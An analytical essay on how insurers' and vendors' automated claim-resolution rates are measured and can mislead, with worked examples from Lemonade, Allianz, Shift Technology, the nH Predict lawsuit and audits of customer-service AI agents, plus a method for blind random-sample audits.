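The intake rate has hardly changed. Meritech's *Lemonade IPO*, an analysis of the company's 2020 stock market filing, already gave it as 96%. AI Jim then finished about a third of claims, according to the passage of the filing that started the dispute over automated denials. Lemonade's Yael Wissner-Levy gave the same figures in London Business School's *How Lemonade tore up the insurance rulebook*. So in 2020 the bot took nearly every report but handed about two thirds of claims to people. Over the next five years, the share of claims finished without staff rose by more than 20 percentage points, an increase that the intake rate does not reflect.

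That rise doesn't necessarily mean the software got better at the same work. When Lemonade filed to sell shares in June 2020, it insured homes and belongings and offered liability cover. It now covers pets and cars too, and in 2025 an executive said it handled well over half of pet claims instantly. As a hypothetical example, suppose the software still finishes 33% of home claims but 65% of pet claims, and pets account for 70% of all claims. The overall rate would be 0.3 × 33% + 0.7 × 65%, or about 55%, without any improvement in home claims. A breakdown by product would show how much of the increase came from better software.

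The wording also changed. In 2020 the bot "paid or declined" the claims, which indicates that refusals counted. The 2025 report calls claims "automated" without mentioning refusals or files that closed when a customer stopped replying. It gives both rates "as of December 31, 2025", so they could cover the whole year, the last few months or some other period.

### The origin of a 97% figure

*LLMs and Agentic AI in Insurance Decision-Making* (Hill, Gong and colleagues, August 2025), a survey of the prospects for AI in African insurance, gives a much higher number. It credits Shift Technology, a French company that sells AI software to insurers, with "97% straight-through claims automation". If that were typical, Allianz and Lemonade would be far behind.

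The survey's source for the figure is *Generative AI in insurance*, a page on Shift Technology's website that the researchers opened in July 2025. A copy of the page from April 2026 doesn't contain the figure. Shift could have removed it in the meantime, but a PDF version whose file name suggests a date in June 2025 doesn't contain it either.

Both versions do give "95–99% accuracy" for claims automation, meaning tasks such as sorting documents, extracting facts from them and assessing the situation behind a claim. The midpoint of that range is 97%, so the survey's automation rate may be a misreported accuracy figure. This explanation is a guess, but the cited source clearly doesn't support the survey's claim.

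The two measures are easy to confuse because both are percentages that companies want to be high. If software read 97% of invoices correctly but an insurer's rules sent every claim to a handler, the insurer's straight-through processing rate would be zero.

Shift Technology's own *AI in Action* gives a far lower figure for straight-through processing, about 7% of claims, without citing a source. A company selling automation has an interest in making the starting point look low, so the 7% is also somewhat suspect. In a sponsored article, *How agentic AI is redefining claims transformation*, Shift employee Behrens writes that many managers know that "only a minority of claims" can be processed this way. It would be strange for Shift to publish that if it had achieved a straight-through rate of 97%.

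The best result that Shift's site describes in any detail is 57%, at an American travel insurer that previously handled about 400,000 claims a year by hand. The software decided to pay 46% of claims and deny 11%. Shift reports 98% accuracy for the decisions to pay but gives no accuracy figure for the denials. If these percentages apply to all 400,000 claims, the software would deny about 44,000 claims a year and decide to pay about 184,000, and about 3,700 of the decisions to pay would be wrong.

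Even the 57% may not be a straight-through processing rate. In Shift's example of a travel claim, the software predicts a decision, summarizes it and passes it to a claims handler "for next steps". Most people would accept the claim as automated if the handler only releases the payment, but if the handler reviews the decision, the 57% measures how often the software makes a recommendation. Shift reports that processing time fell from three weeks to two minutes, which suggests that nobody reviews most of these claims, unless the two minutes cover only the software's part.

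Other percentages have narrower denominators or vaguer numerators. Shift Technology's *Claims Automation* advertises that the company has automated 60% of water damage claims at a European insurer, a figure that excludes other claims, such as those for theft or fire. Hill and colleagues also credit Naked Insurance, a South African company, with an "end-to-end claims completion rate" of about 60%, which they mention alongside its chatbots for policyholders. That rate could mean that the software settled 60% of claims, or that 60% of the people who started a claim with a chatbot finished the form.

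## How to evaluate a reported resolution rate

An insurer can quickly raise its resolution rate by lowering the confidence threshold. Suppose its software closes 42% of claims without staff and gets 2% of them wrong, and a lower threshold raises those figures to 55% and 5%.

Out of every 1,000 claims, the software used to decide 420 and get 2% of them wrong, or 8.4 claims. It now decides 550 and gets 5% wrong, or 27.5 claims. The 19.1 extra errors come from the 130 newly automated claims, so the software gets nearly 15% of those wrong. The insurer could truthfully announce that its resolution rate rose 13 points, even though nobody has improved the software and wrong decisions have more than tripled.

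A low resolution rate can come from a deliberate safeguard. If an insurer refuses 12% of claims and requires a handler to decide every refusal, its software can resolve at most 88% of claims, however accurate it becomes. A competitor that lets software refuse claims might report 95%, and would rank higher by resolution rate even though it protects claimants less.

### Comparing companies with different cases

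Companies also differ in case mix, the proportions of easy and hard cases they receive. The table compares two invented insurers that sell only pet and home insurance.

| | Insurer A | Insurer B |
|---|---|---|
| Pet claims as a share of all claims | 80% | 30% |
| Pet claims closed without staff | 70% | 75% |
| Home claims closed without staff | 20% | 25% |
| All claims closed without staff | 60% | 40% |

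Insurer B's software closes a larger share of both pet and home claims than insurer A's, but its overall rate is 20 percentage points lower because most of its claims concern homes. A fairer comparison applies each insurer's rates to the same mix of claims. If half of each insurer's claims were pet claims, A would close 45% and B 50%. This works only if the categories are narrow enough, because one insurer's pet claims may be mostly vaccinations and another's mostly operations.

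American health insurers' denial rates show how misleading such comparisons can be. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research organization KFF, analyses data that insurers must submit to the government. It reports that UnitedHealth Group denied 12.8% of prior authorization requests wholly or partly, compared with 4.2% at Elevance Health, which makes UnitedHealth look three times as strict.

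But UnitedHealth received 1.0 request per member and Elevance 3.0. Multiplying requests per member by the denial rate gives about 12.8 denials per 100 members at UnitedHealth and 12.6 at Elevance. Humana, with 2.2 requests per member and a denial rate of 5.8%, also comes to about 12.8. Only Centene stands out, at about 36.

UnitedHealth has cut the number of services that need prior authorization and exempts some providers. If an insurer stops requiring authorization for services it would have approved anyway, its denial rate rises even though it denies no more requests than before. If software had been approving those requests, the insurer's resolution rate would fall, even though patients have less paperwork.

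Denials per member are also an imperfect measure, because members' health differs and doctors may not request care they expect the insurer to refuse. A breakdown by type of service would help, but the government doesn't yet collect one. KFF reports that the government is piloting more detailed reporting in 2026 and expects to extend the requirement to all plans in 2027.

### Why appeals undercount mistakes

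Complaints and appeals are the easiest way to find wrong decisions, because claimants identify the errors themselves. However, claimants rarely complain about overpayments, and many never challenge a wrongful denial.

Suppose claimants appeal 10% of denials and the insurer overturns 80% of those. If the overturned denials were wrong and the upheld ones were right, then 8% of all denials are known to be wrong and 2% are known to be right. Nobody has rechecked the other 90%, so the true share of wrong denials could be anywhere from 8% to 98%.

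The 80% would be the error rate for all denials only if appealed denials resembled the rest. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, which would make 80% too high. But illness, age and trust in the insurer also keep people from appealing, and those have little to do with whether the denial was correct.

In KFF's data, Medicare Advantage insurers wholly or partly denied 4.1 million requests in 2024. Patients and providers appealed 11.5% of those denials, and insurers wholly or partly overturned 80.7% of the ones appealed. Insurers therefore overturned about 380,000 denials, or 9.3% of the total. By the same reasoning as before, the true share of wrong denials lies between 9.3% and 97.8%.

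Both ends of this range are uncertain. KFF points out that a successful appeal may mean that the original request lacked required documents. The denial could then have been correct on the evidence available at the time, and some of the 9.3% would not be errors. At the other end, the insurer itself decided these appeals and may have repeated its mistakes in the denials it upheld.

The figures also vary too much between insurers for the average to be a good guide to a particular company. The share of denials appealed ranged from 1.6% at Kaiser to 19.9% at CVS, and the share of appeals that succeeded ranged from 51.0% at Kaiser to 95.5% at Centene. In traditional Medicare, which requires prior authorization for far fewer services, patients and providers appealed 6.4% of denials in 2022 and won 28.7% of those appeals. Appeals therefore showed only 1.8% of its denials to be wrong, but the true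 share could be as high as about 95% because most denials were never appealed.

Appeals are more useful for finding particular faults than for estimating how many there are. If 40 successful appeals all involve the same exclusion, an insurer should check how its software applies that exclusion, including to people who didn't appeal.

### The 90% error rate alleged against nH Predict

Patients and families suing UnitedHealth have used appeal results to derive an error rate for nH Predict, a tool from its subsidiary naviHealth. The tool estimates how much care a patient will need after leaving hospital, for example in a nursing home. According to the plaintiffs' *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), it predicts the length of stay and a discharge date by comparing the patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with a database of six million patients.

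The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth let these predictions override doctors' judgement and told employees to keep nursing home stays within 1% of the predicted number of days. They also allege that the company knew the model had "a 90% error rate".

The plaintiffs give the basis for that number later in the complaint, where they state "upon information and belief" that insurers or judges reverse over 90% of denials in internal appeals or federal administrative proceedings. The phrase means that the plaintiffs believe this but don't claim to know it first-hand. They also put the share of policyholders who appeal at roughly 0.2%. The two figures can't both be literally true, because appeals can't reverse 90% of all denials if patients appeal only 0.2% of them.

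The plaintiffs presumably mean 90% of the denials that patients appealed. If so, appeals have shown only 0.18% of all denials to be wrong, and the true share of wrong denials could be anywhere from 0.18% to 99.98%.

The 0.2% appeal rate is also doubtful, because the complaint's footnote cites an earlier KFF study of plans sold on the Affordable Care Act marketplaces, not Medicare Advantage plans. KFF later reported an appeal rate of 11.5% for Medicare Advantage. At that rate, a 90% reversal rate would mean that at least 10% of denials were wrong, which is serious but far below 90%.

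The error rate for denials also differs from the model's error rate. Suppose the model makes predictions for 1,000 patients, UnitedHealth denies care to 100 of them because of those predictions, and 90 of the denials are wrong. The error rate for denials is 90%, but the company has wrongly denied care to 9% of the patients. Testing the predictions themselves would require clinicians who hadn't seen them to judge how long each patient needed care.

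This criticism of the 90% figure doesn't show that UnitedHealth's denials were mostly right. Gene Lokken, whose estate is the first named plaintiff, was hospitalized in May 2022 with a fractured leg and ankle. UnitedHealth agrees that appeals were made on his behalf and that his plan didn't cover the services he received after the denial. That denial would presumably count as upheld in appeal statistics, and therefore as correct, but the lawsuit disputes that it was correct.

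In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), UnitedHealth Group denies the allegations about the error rate and says the 90% reversal figure appears to describe the whole Medicare Advantage market. *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* reports that a spokesperson for UnitedHealth's subsidiary Optum told the trade publication Becker's that the tool "is not used to make coverage determinations" and serves as a guide to the care a patient may need. According to a company statement in InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*, only medical directors make coverage decisions. The Cigna case shows why that statement isn't enough by itself, since a medical director can sign a decision without making it. It would be more useful to know how often the directors departed from the prediction, and what happened to employees who did.

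Some of that evidence may emerge, because on March 9, 2026, a magistrate judge wholly or partly granted the plaintiffs' requests for documents in six of seven categories, according to another Becker's article, *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. As of September 2026, the court had dismissed most of the original causes of action and had not allowed the plaintiffs to represent other patients. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), issued in May, gave the plaintiffs until December 31 to ask for that permission and required the case to be ready for trial around December 6, 2027. Those dates may change, because the court's *Scheduling Order* (2026), issued in September, extended the deadline for the plaintiffs' experts to October 14 and required the parties to propose changes to the other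 deadlines.

A trial might still not produce an error rate. In *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), the plaintiffs say their losses could be measured by how much members overpaid for insurance, given how UnitedHealth used nH Predict. A court could decide whether members overpaid without deciding how many denials were wrong.

### Auditing a random sample

To estimate how often software is wrong, an insurer has to recheck cases that nobody complained about. It first lists every case the software closed in a given period, including partial payments and files closed because the claimant stopped replying. A random number generator then picks, say, 300 of them. Managers shouldn't replace sampled files that have missing documents, since those may be the ones the software misjudged.

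Handlers decide the chosen cases again without seeing the software's decision. They need the documents that were available at the time, but not the software's summary, confidence score or extracted facts, any of which could lead them to repeat its mistakes.

*Is This Evidence Decision-Critical?* (2026), a study of decisions that follow written rules, used a similar procedure to check its data. Three reviewers examined 400 pairs of cases, drawn at random from 6,913. They couldn't see the models' judgements or one another's answers, and they settled their disagreements before seeing the labels under review. However, they had to assume that each pair's original labels were correct, so they couldn't find errors in them. An insurer that gives its handlers extracted facts similarly assumes that those facts are correct.

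At least two handlers should decide each case, because handlers make mistakes too. If the software were perfect and a single handler misjudged 3% of cases, the audit would report a 3% error rate for the software. Lieberthal and colleagues had two pharmacists score a language model's reading of 20 invented claims on ten measures. Their scores differed by at least two points on a five-point scale in 38 of 200 instances (19%). A third reviewer settled those differences without seeing the scores. About 60% of the differences concerned borderline categories, such as whether a claim's severity was moderate or major.

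An insurer can settle disagreements the same way, by asking a senior handler who doesn't know who made each decision. It should also allow for cases where either decision would be reasonable. Marking those cases right or wrong makes the error rate look more exact than it is.

Suppose the audit finds 12 errors in 300 cases, a rate of 4%. Another random sample would have given a slightly different number, so the insurer should publish a confidence interval. The Wilson interval suits small error rates. With p as the observed rate, n as the sample size and z as 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are

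(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n).

For 12 errors in 300 cases, the Wilson interval is about 2.3% to 6.9%. If a vendor had promised an error rate of 2%, the audit would cast doubt on that promise. Auditing four times as many cases and finding the same error rate would narrow the interval to about 3.0% to 5.3%. The Wilson interval also gives a sensible answer when an audit finds no errors. For 0 in 300, it runs from 0% to 1.3%, whereas the simplest textbook formula gives 0% to 0%.

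The insurer should report wrong payments and wrong denials separately. Its software probably pays many more claims than it denies, so a random sample of 300 claims might contain only 36 denials. If 4 of those are wrong, the estimated error rate for denials is 11%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 4% to 25%. The insurer can get a more precise estimate by drawing a separate, larger sample of denials.

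An insurer that checks equal numbers of payments and denials has to weight the results by each group's share of the software's decisions. Suppose it checks 150 payments and finds 3 errors (2%), and checks 150 denials and finds 15 (10%). If the software pays six claims for every one it denies, its overall error rate is (6 × 2% + 1 × 10%) ÷ 7, or about 3.1%. Without weighting, the result would be 18 errors in 300, or 6%.

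When a file was closed because the claimant stopped responding, there is no decision to repeat. Someone has to contact a sample of those claimants instead and ask whether they still want the money. Some won't answer, and the insurer should publish how many.

Two handlers who each review the same 300 cases, at 15 minutes per decision, would need 150 hours in total. If they disagree on 24 cases and each disagreement takes half an hour to settle, the total rises to 162 hours. That would occupy the hypothetical team of six handlers for almost four working days. An insurer that automates tens of thousands of claims a year can spare this time, and would learn more from the review than from a year of appeal statistics.

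### What recent audits found

*Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the more complete checks of an automated support system. The researchers work at T-Tech, which pays customers a bonus for inviting friends. They built a language-model agent to answer questions about this programme. To compare it with the company's existing bot, which followed set procedures, they randomly assigned about 17,500 conversations to each over eight days.

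| | Existing bot | New agent |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations closed without an operator | 63.3% | 80.8% |
| Repeat contact within 48 hours | 34.1% | 28.9% |
| Reviewed conversations with at least one error | 25.9% | 9.3% |

The researchers tracked repeat contact separately because, as they acknowledge, closing a conversation doesn't necessarily resolve it. If both rates cover the same conversations, the agent closed between 52% and 71% of them without an operator or a repeat contact. The range for the old bot is 29% to 63%. Because the ranges overlap, the published rates alone can't show that the agent did better on this combined measure, though it probably did, since both rates improved.

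Support-quality assessors also reviewed 722 segments of the agent's conversations and found critical errors in 0.7%, with an interval of 0.3% to 1.6%. The company had set a limit of 5% in advance, which is good practice because a company that already knows the result can choose a limit to fit it.

Two versions of an agent can have similar resolution rates but very different rates of critical errors, so a buyer can't judge an agent by its resolution rate alone. In an earlier nine-day trial with 19,118 customers, a version trained to imitate another model's answers closed 82.2% of conversations without an operator, and the version the company chose closed 84.4%. Critical errors occurred in 3.1% of reviewed conversations with the imitating version and 0.9% with the chosen one.

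Both trials compared automated systems with each other, so they don't show whether operators would have served customers better. Questions about referral bonuses are also easier than most insurance claims, and a wrong answer usually costs the customer less.

Stoianov and colleagues found a reason to be cautious about having a language model judge the closed cases, which many companies would prefer because it can read all of them. A model judge that compared answers with operators' templates preferred another version of the agent in 74.2% of the comparisons that weren't ties. In the live trial, that version closed only 78.6% of conversations and had a critical-error rate of 2.8%.

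*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) compared language models' judgments with people's. The models had labelled agents' replies in simulated business tasks as "grounded" (supported by the evidence) or "ungrounded" (unsupported). Two people independently checked 60 replies with each label. They confirmed all 60 "grounded" labels, but one reviewer confirmed only 32 of the "ungrounded" labels and the other only 30. The reviewers agreed with each other on 95% of the replies, so disagreement between them can't explain the result.

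An insurer could badly overstate its problem by publishing the share of cases that a judge like this flags. Suppose the judge flags 10% of closed cases and half of the flags are correct. Then 5% of all cases are flagged and have a real fault. The judge may also miss faults. Finding no misses among 60 unflagged cases is compatible with a miss rate of up to 6% of unflagged cases, which would add another 5.4% of all cases. The true rate could therefore be anywhere from 5% to about 10%, before allowing for uncertainty about the share of flags that are correct. According to the study, its sample can't be used to estimate how common ungrounded replies are, because it deliberately contained equal numbers of both labels.

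A model judge is still a good way to find suspicious cases. To estimate an error rate from its flags, people have to check random samples of both the flagged and the unflagged cases.

Judges and reviewers also leave some cases undecided. *CARE* (2026), which describes a system for improving customer service agents in live use, counts a case as bad only after a review and a further check confirm it. Inconclusive cases count as neither failures nor passes. The paper rightly calls the resulting rate a conservative lower bound. If reviewers confirmed 24 faults among 800 settled cases but couldn't settle another 200, the reported rate would be 3%, but the true rate would be about 22% if all 200 were faulty. A company that publishes such a rate should also publish the number of inconclusive cases.

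### Checks that go beyond closed files

An audit of closed files can't show what would have happened if a person had handled the case, or how hard it was to reach a person, but other checks can.

| Check | What it can detect | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| Run the software without effect before launch | Wrong decisions and needless referrals, before they affect anyone | Computing, handlers' time on disagreements, and a delay in savings |
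| Send some eligible cases to staff at random | Worse outcomes for claimants who deal with software, including giving up | Staff time on cases that software could have closed |
| Follow reopened cases across channels | Unsolved problems that come back by phone, email or complaint | Linking separate records, and months of waiting |
| Break results down by group | Errors that fall mainly on some claimants | Larger samples and sensitive personal data |
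| Measure the time to reach a person | Obstacles that raise the rate by wearing people out | Little, if the system already records times |

In a trial that doesn't affect claimants, the software decides real claims while handlers decide them as usual, and only the handlers' decisions go out. The handlers don't see the software's answers, because they might follow them. Lieberthal and colleagues' prototype cost between $0.50 and $5.00 per claim to run, so a trial on 2,000 claims with similar software would cost $1,000 to $10,000 in computing. Staff should review a sample of the claims where the software and the handler agreed, as well as those where they differed, because both may have made the same mistake. The trial can't show how claimants react to the software, since they never deal with it.

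Randomly sending some eligible cases to staff shows how claimants react to software compared with people. Suppose an insurer assigns 2,000 claims to software and 2,000 to handlers, and 200 people give up with the software but only 120 with the handlers. The difference is 4 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 2.3 to 5.7, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The insurer has to assign claims before the conversation begins and count each one in its original group. If it moved claims that were too hard for the software into the handlers' group, the software's group would be left with easier claims and its results would look better than they should.

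Randomly assigning claims to software or people can also show whether software pays less for similar losses. But a difference in payments doesn't show which group received the right amount, so the insurer would need to audit claims from both.

To follow reopened cases, the insurer should match contacts by policy or claim number rather than by conversation, so that a claimant who closes the chat window and phones the next day counts as having returned. Some repeat contacts are about something new, so staff should read a sample before the insurer treats them all as failures. Stoianov and colleagues used a 48-hour window and Zendesk uses 72 hours, but both would be too short for most insurance claims. This check will miss claimants who don't return because they wrongly believe the insurer was right.

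Estimating error rates by group requires larger samples than most audits provide. If people who write in a second language make up a tenth of claimants, a sample of 300 includes about 30 of them. One error among those 30 gives a rate of 3%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.6% to 17%. The insurer can draw extra cases from smaller groups and weight them, as it would for denials.

The judge may also treat groups differently. In *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026), one criterion for whether a call resolved the customer's issue is that the customer acknowledges the resolution before the call ends, for instance with "okay" or "thanks". People who are upset or have different habits of politeness may not do so even when the agent has solved the problem. A simple test is to change only the customer's name or dialect in a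 transcript and see whether the verdict changes.

The time to reach a person should be measured from when a claimant first asks for one, not from when the software starts the transfer. The measure also has to include claimants who gave up. Suppose 100 claimants ask for a handler, 60 reach one after an average wait of six minutes, and 40 leave before anyone answers. The six-minute average would leave out the 40, so a better figure to publish is the share of all 100 who reached a person within ten minutes. Staff can also make test calls, which would catch software that doesn't recognise a request for a person and so never records the start of the wait.

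### What a published rate should disclose

A reader can judge a resolution rate if the company publishes a few other facts with it. The table applies them to Allianz's 2025 figure for German pet insurance, where it processed 49.7% of claims fully automatically.

| What to disclose | What Allianz has published |
|---|---|
| What counts as automated, out of how many cases, and when | "Fully automated processing" in 2025, without the number of claims |
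| Payments, reductions, refusals and abandoned files, each with its own share | Not given |
| Which cases go to staff, and any change in those rules during the year | Uncertain cases go to experts, with no threshold or history |
| The rate for each main type of case | One product in one country, with no split between routine bills and operations |
| Wrong payments and wrong denials found in a blind audit, with intervals | Not given |
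| Cases reopened through any channel, and the waiting period | Not given |
| How long people take to reach a member of staff | Customers always have access to a human contact, with no times |

Allianz's figure is better than many because it covers a single product in a single country over a stated year. It is good evidence that software can handle about half of such claims without staff, but it doesn't show how well the software decides them. The figure would be the same whether 1% of the automated decisions were wrong, which is about 5 mistakes per 1,000 claims, or 5%, which is about 25.

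Allianz may already have some of the missing information. If it has dashboards for German pet claims like the ones for Australian food claims, it could publish how often the AI's outputs differ from the actual outcomes. But an actual outcome is only what the insurer did, so a wrongful refusal that nobody challenged would appear on the dashboard as a match. Allianz would need handlers to decide a random sample of claims again to find such refusals.
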